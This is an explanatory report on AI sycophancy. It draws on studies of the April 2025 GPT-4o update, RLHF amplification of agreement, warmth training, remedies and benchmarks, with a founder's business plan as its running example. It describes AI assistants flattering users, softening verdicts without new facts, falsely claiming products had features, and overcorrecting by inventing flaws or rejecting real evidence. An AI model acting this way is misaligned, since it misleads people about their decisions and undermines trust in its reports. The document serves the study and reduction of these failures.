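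They also found that telling a model to put accuracy first can make it cold. With that instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy fell from 64% to 7%, but its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42% in a separate set of conversations about how it treats people's feelings and choices. Instructions to be both firm and proportionately warm cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

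An informal test in TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) shows a subtler way of giving in. GPT-6 kept to the right answer through three challenges on the capital of Australia and three on whether 51 is prime. When asked which of two friends was more to blame for a missed birthday dinner, it never switched sides, but after two challenges with no new facts, it went from a firm verdict to saying that friend was "only slightly" more to blame. This was a single conversation, but assessing a business plan also takes judgement, so an assistant could soften its critique in the same way, from "not strong enough to resign on" to "a few risks to watch", without reversing itself.

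As a safeguard, the assistant can compare each new reply with its first verdict. If the verdict has softened, the assistant should be able to name the fact or argument that softened it. The gym's orders are a reason of this kind, unlike the complaint about support.

### Helping a founder who goes ahead anyway

If the founder understands the risk and resigns anyway, the assistant shouldn't withhold help until they change their mind, or help half-heartedly. It only needs to say something like, "You know my concern about churn, so I won't keep repeating it. Let's limit how much you could lose."

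The founder could resign on Friday and still put off renting the full kitchen until the sixty-customer trial is over. Two months of living costs come to $8,000, and winning the customers might cost up to $9,000, so the trial would use about $17,000 plus some hourly kitchen rent. Two months of the full launch would cost $26,000 before any spending to win customers. The assistant can also suggest that the founder put the most they are willing to lose in a separate account, and close the business if that money runs out. It could help draft a resignation letter that keeps the founder on good terms with the employer, in case they want to go back.

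A new commitment is a good reason to raise the flaw again. If the founder later asks for help with a five-year lease or a $50,000 loan from a parent, the amount at risk has changed, and with the loan, the parent may bear the loss. The assistant should explain how the flaw affects that decision, then help with whatever the founder chooses.

### Requests to polish the plan or make a pitch deck

If the founder wants only better wording, the assistant should edit the plan but still mention a decisive flaw in a sentence or two at the top: "I've edited the plan below. The 5% churn figure is worth checking before you rely on the plan, because a more typical one would more than triple the subscribers you need." Minor flaws can wait until the founder asks. If the founder says they already know about the churn problem, the assistant can finish the editing without raising it again.

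A pitch deck is meant to persuade, so the assistant can lead with the strongest true points, but investors will also rely on what it says. At 5% monthly churn the average customer stays for 20 months, so the founder might ask for a slide that says "our customers stay for 20 months". With no customers yet, that would be false. "We assume 5% monthly churn and are testing it with 60 customers" is honest and prepares the founder for the question an investor is likely to ask.

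### A founder in distress

Suppose the founder writes, "I can't face another month in that office. This plan is all I've got." Before bringing up churn rates, the assistant should acknowledge what the founder has described, without exaggerating it by, say, calling it trauma, and ask how bad things are. If anything suggests the founder may be in danger, the assistant should help them reach a crisis service or someone who can be with them before discussing the business.

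If the founder is exhausted but safe, the assistant still has to give its verdict before Friday, but it can be brief: "That sounds miserable, and wanting to leave makes sense. I don't think this plan can pay your rent yet, so let's look at other ways out too." The founder might be able to take leave, work fewer hours or find a different job, then test the dinner kits when the rent doesn't depend on them. The rest of the critique can wait until the founder is ready to look at the numbers.

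## Why assistants flatter and how training can change it

Models defer to users partly because of how developers train them. In *preference training*, a developer trains a model to give answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate higher. If the raters like agreement, the model learns to agree. OpenAI has described how this went wrong in one of its products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

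On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pitched it a joke business selling literal "shit on a stick". The user said on Reddit that ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. That would be a quarter of the dinner-kit founder's savings.

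OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't disclose how it weighted the signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

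OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as maths, coding and chat, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch flattery because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve.

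Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Late on the Sunday after the release, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even if user trials looked good, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to let volunteers try some versions early. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, so nobody outside the company could verify them.

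### How a slight preference for praise grows

The usual form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people are shown pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer in each pair. The developer then uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers by predicting how much people will like them. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

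Suppose people compare flattering and frank replies to business plans, and the flattering reply wins 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns that into a score gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next in an idealised version of the training. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. For the two kinds of reply, this gives:

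new odds of flattery = old odds × (55/45)^β

If the assistant flattered founders in 20% of its replies before training, the share changes like this:

| Training pressure (β) | Flattering replies |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters prefer flattery only 55% of the time in every row. The assistant ends up flattering far more often than that because training keeps pushing it towards whatever scores slightly higher.

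If the frank reply won 55% of the comparisons, a pressure of 10 would instead reduce flattery from 20% to about 3%. This example is simplified because it gives every flattering reply the same score. In practice, a few flattering replies with very high scores can dominate under strong pressure, even if frank replies score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They used factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and for each one they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing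 replies had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest.

Preference training increases flattery on the kinds of questions where the reward model scores agreement higher than disagreement. The problem may be worse for business plans than for trivia, because raters can't check a churn figure as easily as they can look up a fact.

### How much people prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, provides the best-known early evidence. It found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In the human preference data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful the answers were.

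In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues re-examined this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found a weaker preference. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI grader to compare the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected in three datasets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | More agreeable answer won, ignoring ties |
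| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference was reasonable, because people often favoured agreement when the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena showed a 23-percentage-point preference for agreement, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

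Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. That is fair, but a 59% win rate isn't reassuring, since the example above started from only 55%. The researchers also didn't train a model on the data, so they couldn't measure how much training would amplify the preference.

Rewarding justified agreement can also teach an assistant to agree when it shouldn't. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses arithmetic examples in which the user always gives the correct answer and the assistant confirms it. A model trained on these examples learns to confirm users' answers even when they are wrong. An assistant trained only on deserved praise for good business plans might similarly learn to praise every plan.

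Information about a user can also make an assistant more likely to agree without justification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited unjustified agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from those who seemed open to it. A founder who writes "please be supportive" may well seem closed to disagreement.

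### What flattery does to the people who get it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The study also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the Reddit posts were chosen so that the human rate was zero, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

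The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who got affirming replies felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were smallest in the live conversations. Participants also rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

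One experiment varied the tone of replies separately from their verdict, making some warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect came from what the reply endorsed. By the same logic, a flat "your plan is ready" could mislead the dinner-kit founder as much as an enthusiastic one. The result also suggests that an assistant can deliver bad news gently without weakening it.

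These were personal conflicts that often called for an apology, so the effects may differ in size for business plans. The study also had no neutral replies, so it can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The researchers had found that people often took a neutral reply as approval, which is another reason for an assistant to state its verdict on a plan outright.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to fix flattery, because the replies that distort people's judgement also bring them back. A company that measures success by ratings and return visits would see flattery as an improvement, as OpenAI did in its user trial.

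### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a model more sycophantic while trying only to make it friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content, and trained five models on the results.

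The warm models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages for the four sets of questions (5 to 9 points).

The researchers checked whether any retraining would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on a cold, direct version of the same replies, and error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so warmth seems to be the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and maths, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

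This is consistent with the finding that tone made no difference, because the two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues kept the verdict fixed and changed the tone, which didn't affect readers' judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to change their tone, and the models' answers changed as well. They suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns one habit picks up the other.

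If so, training examples should include warm disagreement, such as a friendly reply that tells a founder the numbers don't work. Ibrahim and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it.

### Better raters and corrected data

The most direct remedy is to collect better comparisons. A developer can use raters who have no stake in the answer, tell them to check the facts, and include enough cases where the user is wrong. The resulting reward model should favour agreement less.

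Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people tend to reward replies that match their own mistakes. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs buttons do let users rate the answers to their own questions. The dinner-kit founder, who hopes to resign on Friday, would be rating the reply about their own plan.

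Judging by the Community Alignment data, a different way of collecting ratings can almost remove the preference for agreement. But that dataset also used different people, questions and instructions, so it is hard to say which of these helped. Raters also need a clear rule for telling sycophancy from kindness. Li and colleagues propose a three-condition rule that could work, though they have tried it on only 48 examples. Even a careful rater may choose the more pleasant reply if they don't know what churn is normal for meal kits.

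A developer can instead leave the ratings alone and correct the reward, subtracting a penalty whenever the assistant agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the score gap, so flattery would stay at its starting rate of 20% however strong the training. Papadatos and Freedman found in 2024 that a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues designed a version meant to change the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible, but they have not yet tested it.

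The penalty requires a program that can detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees only by leaving something out. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false. Applying the penalty to every business plan would discourage praise for the good ones too.

### Written principles and AI raters

Developers can also replace many of the human raters with a model that compares answers against written principles. Anthropic introduced a version of this, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. An AI rater has no personal stake in the business plan, and it can apply the same principles to millions of answers. However, the result depends on how the developer words those principles.

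Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how the wording of a grading guide can reward sycophancy. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI rater favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a grading guide for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

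The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each guide and with a guide for the opposite value. Unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% with the original guides and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points, and was still growing when training ended. For 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions, so written principles don't produce sycophancy in general. But a developer who wants a supportive assistant should say that support includes telling a founder about a decisive flaw.

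### Rewarding the assistant for finding a flaw

A developer could plant a flaw in a sound plan and reward the assistant for naming it, without needing raters to judge the plan. In the dinner-kit plan, the flaw might be an unrealistically low churn figure. The assistant would get no reward for being charming. This works only for flaws that someone thought to plant, so the assistant could become very good at spotting low churn figures and still miss that a product is illegal.

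A similar method trains a separate critic, whose comments can help human raters or the assistant itself. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique computer code, using programs in which people had inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. A critic of business plans would be harder to check, because nobody can test a plan by running it like a program.

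Invented bugs are an example of *overcorrection*, in which a model rewarded for criticism learns to find fault everywhere. To see why this happens, suppose the assistant earns one point for naming a real flaw, loses c points for a *false alarm* (an objection to a flaw the plan doesn't have), and gets nothing for staying silent. If it puts the probability of a flaw at p, objecting scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is better than staying silent whenever p is above c/(1 + c).

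| Penalty for a false alarm (c) | Objecting pays if the chance of a flaw is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

If training doesn't penalize the assistant for objecting to sound plans, its best strategy is to object to every plan. The training set must also include sound plans, because otherwise the penalty would never apply.

The remedy is to train on *matched pairs*, two versions of a plan that differ only in whether a particular flaw is present. If the assistant earns a point for objecting to the flaw and loses a point for objecting when it is absent, objecting to both versions scores zero, the same as saying nothing. To score higher, it has to notice the difference. Matched pairs can still fail if the planted flaws are clumsy, because the assistant may learn to spot the edit instead of the business problem. The developer can also keep some pairs out of training and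 use them as a test.

The opposite mistake is to reward agreement with users who are wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) includes this mistake in an experiment on simple sums, in which a model has to say whether the user's answer is right. The model earns one point for calling a wrong answer wrong and nothing for calling a right answer wrong. It earns s points for accepting a wrong answer, where s is how easily the evaluator is pleased. It earns one point or s, whichever is higher, for accepting a right answer.

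If s, the reward for accepting a mistake, is 0, the model earns more reward on average by objecting whenever it estimates that the answer is more likely wrong than right. If s is 0.5, it must put the chance that the answer is wrong at 67% or higher. If s is 1 or more, objecting never earns more than agreeing. So even a partial reward for accepting mistakes trains a model to keep quiet about a flaw it has probably noticed.

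The experiment labels each training example with a value s, between 0.5 and 1.5, that represents how easily the evaluator is pleased. The researchers then run the model with a label for an evaluator whom agreement can't please, hoping it will behave more strictly than training required. This could help a developer who can't find perfect raters but can tell which ones are lenient. However, the experiment uses single-digit sums, which are very different from business plans, and a developer may not know how lenient each rater is.

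### Rating the advice after its consequences

The founder may like a flattering reply at first and regret it months later. *Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* accounts for this delay by showing raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method mainly on small models that acted as shopping assistants. Each assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. During training, a larger model played the customer and chose whether to buy. It rated one group of assistants straight after the conversation and the other only after learning whether the product met its needs.

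Among the assistants trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while customers' actual benefit fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none of the three did. The assistant trained with hindsight admitted this. The researchers then tried both kinds of assistant on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
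| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary ratings are misleading. People were almost equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought.

In simulations, hindsight training also left customers considerably better off when the assistants recommended restaurants or courses. But a model given hindsight training on shopping improved only slightly on a separate test of sycophancy, scoring 0.667 compared with 0.685 for the original model, where lower is better. The model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700.

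For the dinner-kit plan, a developer could simulate the nine months after the resignation and show the rater how much of the savings was left. The simulation would need a realistic churn figure, because using the founder's 5% would reward the assistant for approving the plan. Liang and colleagues argue that a flawed simulation is still better than a rater's immediate hopes, because the assistant can't influence it by sounding optimistic. This removes an incentive to mislead, but the assistant would still learn the simulation's mistakes.

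The method can also overcorrect, making the assistant too discouraging. Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing new before giving their second rating. Similarly, a founder who gives up a good plan never sees it succeed, and so may never regret following discouraging advice. A simulation for business plans should therefore also show what would have happened to the plans that founders dropped.

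Training on real outcomes would avoid the simulation's errors, but outcomes arrive slowly and depend on much besides the advice. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem of credit assignment. If a business closes two years after a conversation, a developer can hardly tell which reply contributed, but the developer does have millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train on. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose a "coach" mode that is trained for their long-term well-being and challenges them. That would respect the founder's choice, but founders who hope for encouragement are probably the least likely to switch it on.

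### Prompts and changes inside the model

Instructions are the easiest remedy, because they need no training. A developer or user can tell the model to put accuracy first and not to agree merely to please. As the previous section described, such instructions can cut sycophancy sharply, but they can also make replies cold. Founders can also start a chat with the assistant's memory turned off to leave out their personal profile, since profiles made all 14 models in the Meta study more agreeable.

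Letting the model reason before it answers may also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the effect of pushback depends on how much a model is allowed to write before answering. With room to reason, a model can correct its own mistakes when challenged, even if the challenge contains no new information. This supports having the assistant recheck the sums whenever a founder objects.

Developers can also adjust a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *activation steering*, researchers compare the activations behind sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to find a direction that separates them, then shift the activations toward the non-sycophantic side while the model writes. This changes the model's behaviour without retraining it, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a founder using ChatGPT doesn't have.

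*Room to Reconsider* describes a recent analysis in which steering a model with a direction associated with sycophancy also suppressed its agreement with users who were right.

### When a model stops listening

Overcorrection can also make a model ignore good evidence. In the previous section, the assistant withdrew its objection after the founder produced orders from a gym that showed churn of about 6%. A model trained or instructed to resist users might have kept objecting.

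*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested this on questions where the user or a more credible source suggested an answer. In half the cases, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time compared with Sonnet's 78%. But Opus also adopted the more credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

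Neither result is good. Half the suggestions were correct, so Opus must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones from the credible source, and Sonnet must have accepted nearly all the wrong ones. Across models, including those given prompts or steering to reduce sycophancy, the ones that resisted users more also tended to resist better evidence.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off when researchers changed models through training. The trade-off often persisted even when they trained models both to resist empty pressure and to accept real evidence. One reason may be that the two behaviours depend on overlapping parts of the model. Steering designed to avoid the overlap brought modest improvements that varied by model.

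Training a model to reason about what the user says seems to work better than training it to be sceptical. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested several training methods on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Models trained simply to doubt users rejected many of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which rewards good reasoning, accepted 65% to 80%, depending on the model, and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

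These users offered only an answer, whereas the dinner-kit founder brought three months of orders. Training for business advice should therefore include some conversations where the founder pushes back with nothing new and others where the founder brings real evidence. It should reward the assistant for keeping its verdict in the first kind and changing it in the second.

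## Testing whether criticism is honest and useful

An assistant can learn to sound frank without getting better at telling a bad plan from a good one. A test therefore needs to include sound plans as well as flawed ones, and to check whether the assistant's verdict changes when the plan stays the same but the user's hopes differ. Anyone who can use the assistant can run such a test, but finding out whether the assistant's criticism leaves founders better off takes a much longer study.

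### A sound twin for the dinner-kit plan

The test uses matched pairs, like those in the previous section. This is the pair for the dinner-kit plan:

| | Sample plan | Sound twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly churn | 5% | 8% |
| Acquisition cost | $40 | $60 |
| Source of both figures | The founder's assumption | A trial with 200 strangers who paid full price |
| Monthly value of a subscriber | $24, if the assumptions hold | $26 − 0.08 × $60 = $21.20 |
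| Subscribers needed to cover fixed costs | 375, if the assumptions hold | About 425 |

The twin has worse numbers, so an assistant that looks only at the figures will prefer the sample plan. To do well, it has to notice that nobody has tested the 5% and the $40.

The twin must be sound, or the test will penalize correct objections. If 16 of the 200 customers left in a month, the true churn is probably between 5% and 13%. Even at 13%, about 495 subscribers would cover the fixed costs. If 170 of the trial customers stay on and the founder adds 100 a month at $60 each, then after about seven months the business would also cover the founder's living costs, having used roughly half the savings. Both versions should also state that the $26 margin allows for skipped weeks. Otherwise an assistant could fairly object that the twin ignores them.

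### Scoring the pairs

The score is the share of flawed plans whose flaw the assistant names, minus the share of sound twins that draw the same objection. These results are invented:

| Assistant | Names the flaw in flawed plans | Raises it against sound twins | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discerning | 75% | 30% | 45 |
| Harsh | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| Flattering | 5% | 2% | 3 |

A test with only flawed plans would rank the harsh assistant first. When the test also includes the unflawed twin of each plan, the harsh assistant does about as badly as the flatterer, because neither can tell the two versions apart.

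The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as naming the flaw. "Keep an eye on churn" shouldn't count for either version, since it applies to any subscription business. The reply should say that the churn and acquisition figures have no evidence behind them and that the plan fails if they are wrong. The tester can also adapt the *deletion test* used by Pulipaka and colleagues, in which a judge finds the sentence that most favours the user and asks whether the recommendation would change without it. Here the tester would imagine deleting the sentence about churn. If the advice about resigning would stay the same, the assistant mentioned the flaw but didn't use it in its advice.

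Recording how a reply failed also helps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several ways for a reply to endorse a user's view without saying "I agree". It can omit an uncomfortable concern, hedge in a way that still points to the answer the user wants, match the user's certainty, or defer when it should engage. "Only you can know whether 5% is realistic" would be a failure of the last kind, because the assistant can look up what other meal-kit companies lose.

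The test needs many different pairs. Running the dinner-kit pair fifty times shows how consistently an assistant treats that plan, but not whether it would spot an illegal offer or a courier who could take the whole profit margin. A score of 45 has a margin of error of about 12 points either way with 100 different pairs, and about 6 with 400. For someone trying ten pairs at home, it is nearly 40 points, so only a very large difference between two assistants would be meaningful. Each plan should go into a new chat with the memory turned off.

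### Changing whose plan it is

The next test keeps the plan the same and changes who the user says wrote it. In one chat the user says "I wrote this plan", in another "I found this plan online", and in a third "a competitor wrote this plan". Each time, the user asks for a rating out of ten, which should stay the same because the plan does. If the ratings are 7, 5 and 4, the assistant adds two points for the user's own work and takes one off for a competitor's.

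Earlier findings suggest that a model's response often changes with how the user frames the question. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which opinions swayed models more when users stated them in the first person than in the third. *SyPS* (2026) gives an example from Reddit, where someone asked whether they were wrong to want payment for emotional labour. The model's verdict was that the poster was wrong when the question was neutral, but the verdict changed when the user seemed to want validation.

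The tester should compare only the ratings from the three chats, since the advice may reasonably differ when a founder can't fix a competitor's plan. An assistant that gives every plan a 9 would also pass the framing test, so it makes sense to run the test on both versions of each pair and check that the sound version gets the higher rating in all three chats.

### Adding the founder's hopes

A third test adds a message showing that the founder hopes for support, then measures how much less often the assistant names the plan's flaw. If the assistant names the flaw in 75% of neutral chats and 50% of chats that end with "I resign on Friday, please be supportive", the rate falls by 25 percentage points. The tester should also add the message to the matching plans without the flaw, because the assistant might respond to it by objecting less to everything.

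The wording of a question can substantially change how often a model agrees with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 choices, from naming a cat to accepting a job offer. The user favoured each option half the time, so a model's own preference cancelled out. Ending with "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than ending with "right?". Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better name drew 24 points more agreement than the plain question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

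Newer models tend to agree less often when the user adds "right?". The drop was 39 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. This doesn't necessarily show independence, since GPT-5.6 Luna also agreed 28 points less after "right?" but 48 points more when the user had "settled on" a choice. Parikh can't say what caused the drop. If developers trained models not to agree with that kind of question, a test that used only "right?" could make the models look unaffected by the user's phrasing even if other phrasings still swayed them.

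The wording of the neutral question also affects the result. On average, models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. "Right?" appears to lower agreement much more when the second question is the baseline. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) similarly criticizes sycophancy benchmarks for each using a single template. A tester with a dinner-kit plan should therefore use several neutral requests and several ways of expressing hope that the plan is good, including tentative ones such as "I think this is ready, maybe?"

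### Scoring probabilities

Matched pairs test whether the assistant finds the flaw. To test calibration, the tester asks for probabilities and waits. The *Brier score* is the average squared error of those probabilities, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Here is an invented set for one founder:

| Forecast | Stated chance | Did it happen? | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
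| At least 44 of 60 trial customers still order after two months | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A new customer costs more than $90 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The courier raises its price within six months | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| The founder finds a kitchen to rent by the hour | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The average is about 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The courier accounts for most of the error, because squaring makes a confident mistake count much more than a mild one. An assistant that tells founders they are certain to fail would score 1 each time one of them succeeds.

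Four forecasts are too few to judge an assistant, so the tester needs hundreds, preferably about many founders. The score also needs a baseline. If only one trial in ten meets its target, an assistant that always says 10% scores 0.09 without reading any plans, so a good assistant has to beat 0.09. VCBench doesn't provide this baseline, because it scores yes-or-no predictions made from founders' careers.

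### What existing benchmarks would miss

No public test of sycophancy seems to cover business plans specifically. Existing tests measure related behaviour, and most would give a good score to at least one bad critique of the dinner-kit plan.

The best-known test is *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures *social sycophancy*, in which a model protects the user's self-image too much. It compares models with people on behaviours such as validating feelings, avoiding clear guidance and accepting the user's assumptions. Models used indirect language in 87% of replies, far more often than people did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which used GPT-4o as the judge, reports that the released test sets contain 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption.

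The harsh reply quoted earlier, which called the plan a fantasy, would do very well on *ELEPHANT* because it validates nothing, is direct and rejects the founder's assumptions. The good reply could lose marks for acknowledging that Friday is close because, as Pulipaka and colleagues point out, *ELEPHANT* counts acknowledgement as sycophancy. The measure of accepted assumptions also has little room to show a difference. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, models scored between 93 and 100 out of 100 on it, with or without prompts and steering against sycophancy.

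Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid using a judge. They push a model towards an answer, then away from it, and compare how often it gives that answer:

S = log₁₀ (share after a push towards the answer ÷ share after a push away from it)

The formula also adds a tiny constant to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. If an assistant calls a plan sound 60% of the time when the user is certain it is, and 30% of the time when the user is certain it isn't, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. An assistant that ignores the user's opinion scores 0. On moral disputes from Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52.

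An assistant that calls every plan sound would also score 0, so SWAY detects movement but not error. It also can't score a written critique, because it uses one-word answers. Very high scores are hard to interpret. Mistral reached 5.97 in one condition, which is possible only if it never gave the answer when pushed away from it, so the size of that score comes mostly from the tiny constant.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people to rate chatbot conversations, and reduced 30 statements to eight that cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots instructed to flatter scored about 4 out of 5, and those instructed to challenge the user scored a little under 3. The scale measures how a conversation comes across, so it doesn't require correct answers. But an assistant would score as more sycophantic for enthusiastically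 supporting a flawed plan's sound twin, even though the sound plan deserves enthusiasm.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, estimate how much praise a piece of work deserves, given its quality and what one would expect from that person, and count only the excess. Praise for correct arithmetic may be fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excess praise in 1.3% of its replies to economics questions with definite answers and 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning. A business plan involves both calculation and judgement, so the rate for business plans could fall anywhere between those figures. The measure would miss a reply that leaves out the flaw but praises nothing, and it never penalises a reply for praising too little.

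The table gives recent scores from three of these tests. They aren't comparable with each other.

| Test | What it counts | Recent results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Conversations with a sycophantic failure | GPT-6 Astra 27%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 42%, GLM 5.3 55% |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Replies with excess praise | Claude Sonnet 4.6 12%, GPT-5.4 15%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 32% |
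| Bhalla and Gligorić | Movement on moral disputes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.13, Mistral Large 3 0.52 |

The first is the most like a founder's chat, and some of its scenarios involve feedback on work that users share. Its six subject areas include careers and finance but not business plans. Most of the failures came from repeated pushback, but on average models also weighed the evidence unfairly in 18% of conversations and gave disproportionate praise or blame in 16%. Either fault could spoil a first critique. None of the 16 runs recorded a violation of the rule against ignoring new evidence, so these scenarios can't be used to rank models on how well they respond when a founder produces real orders.

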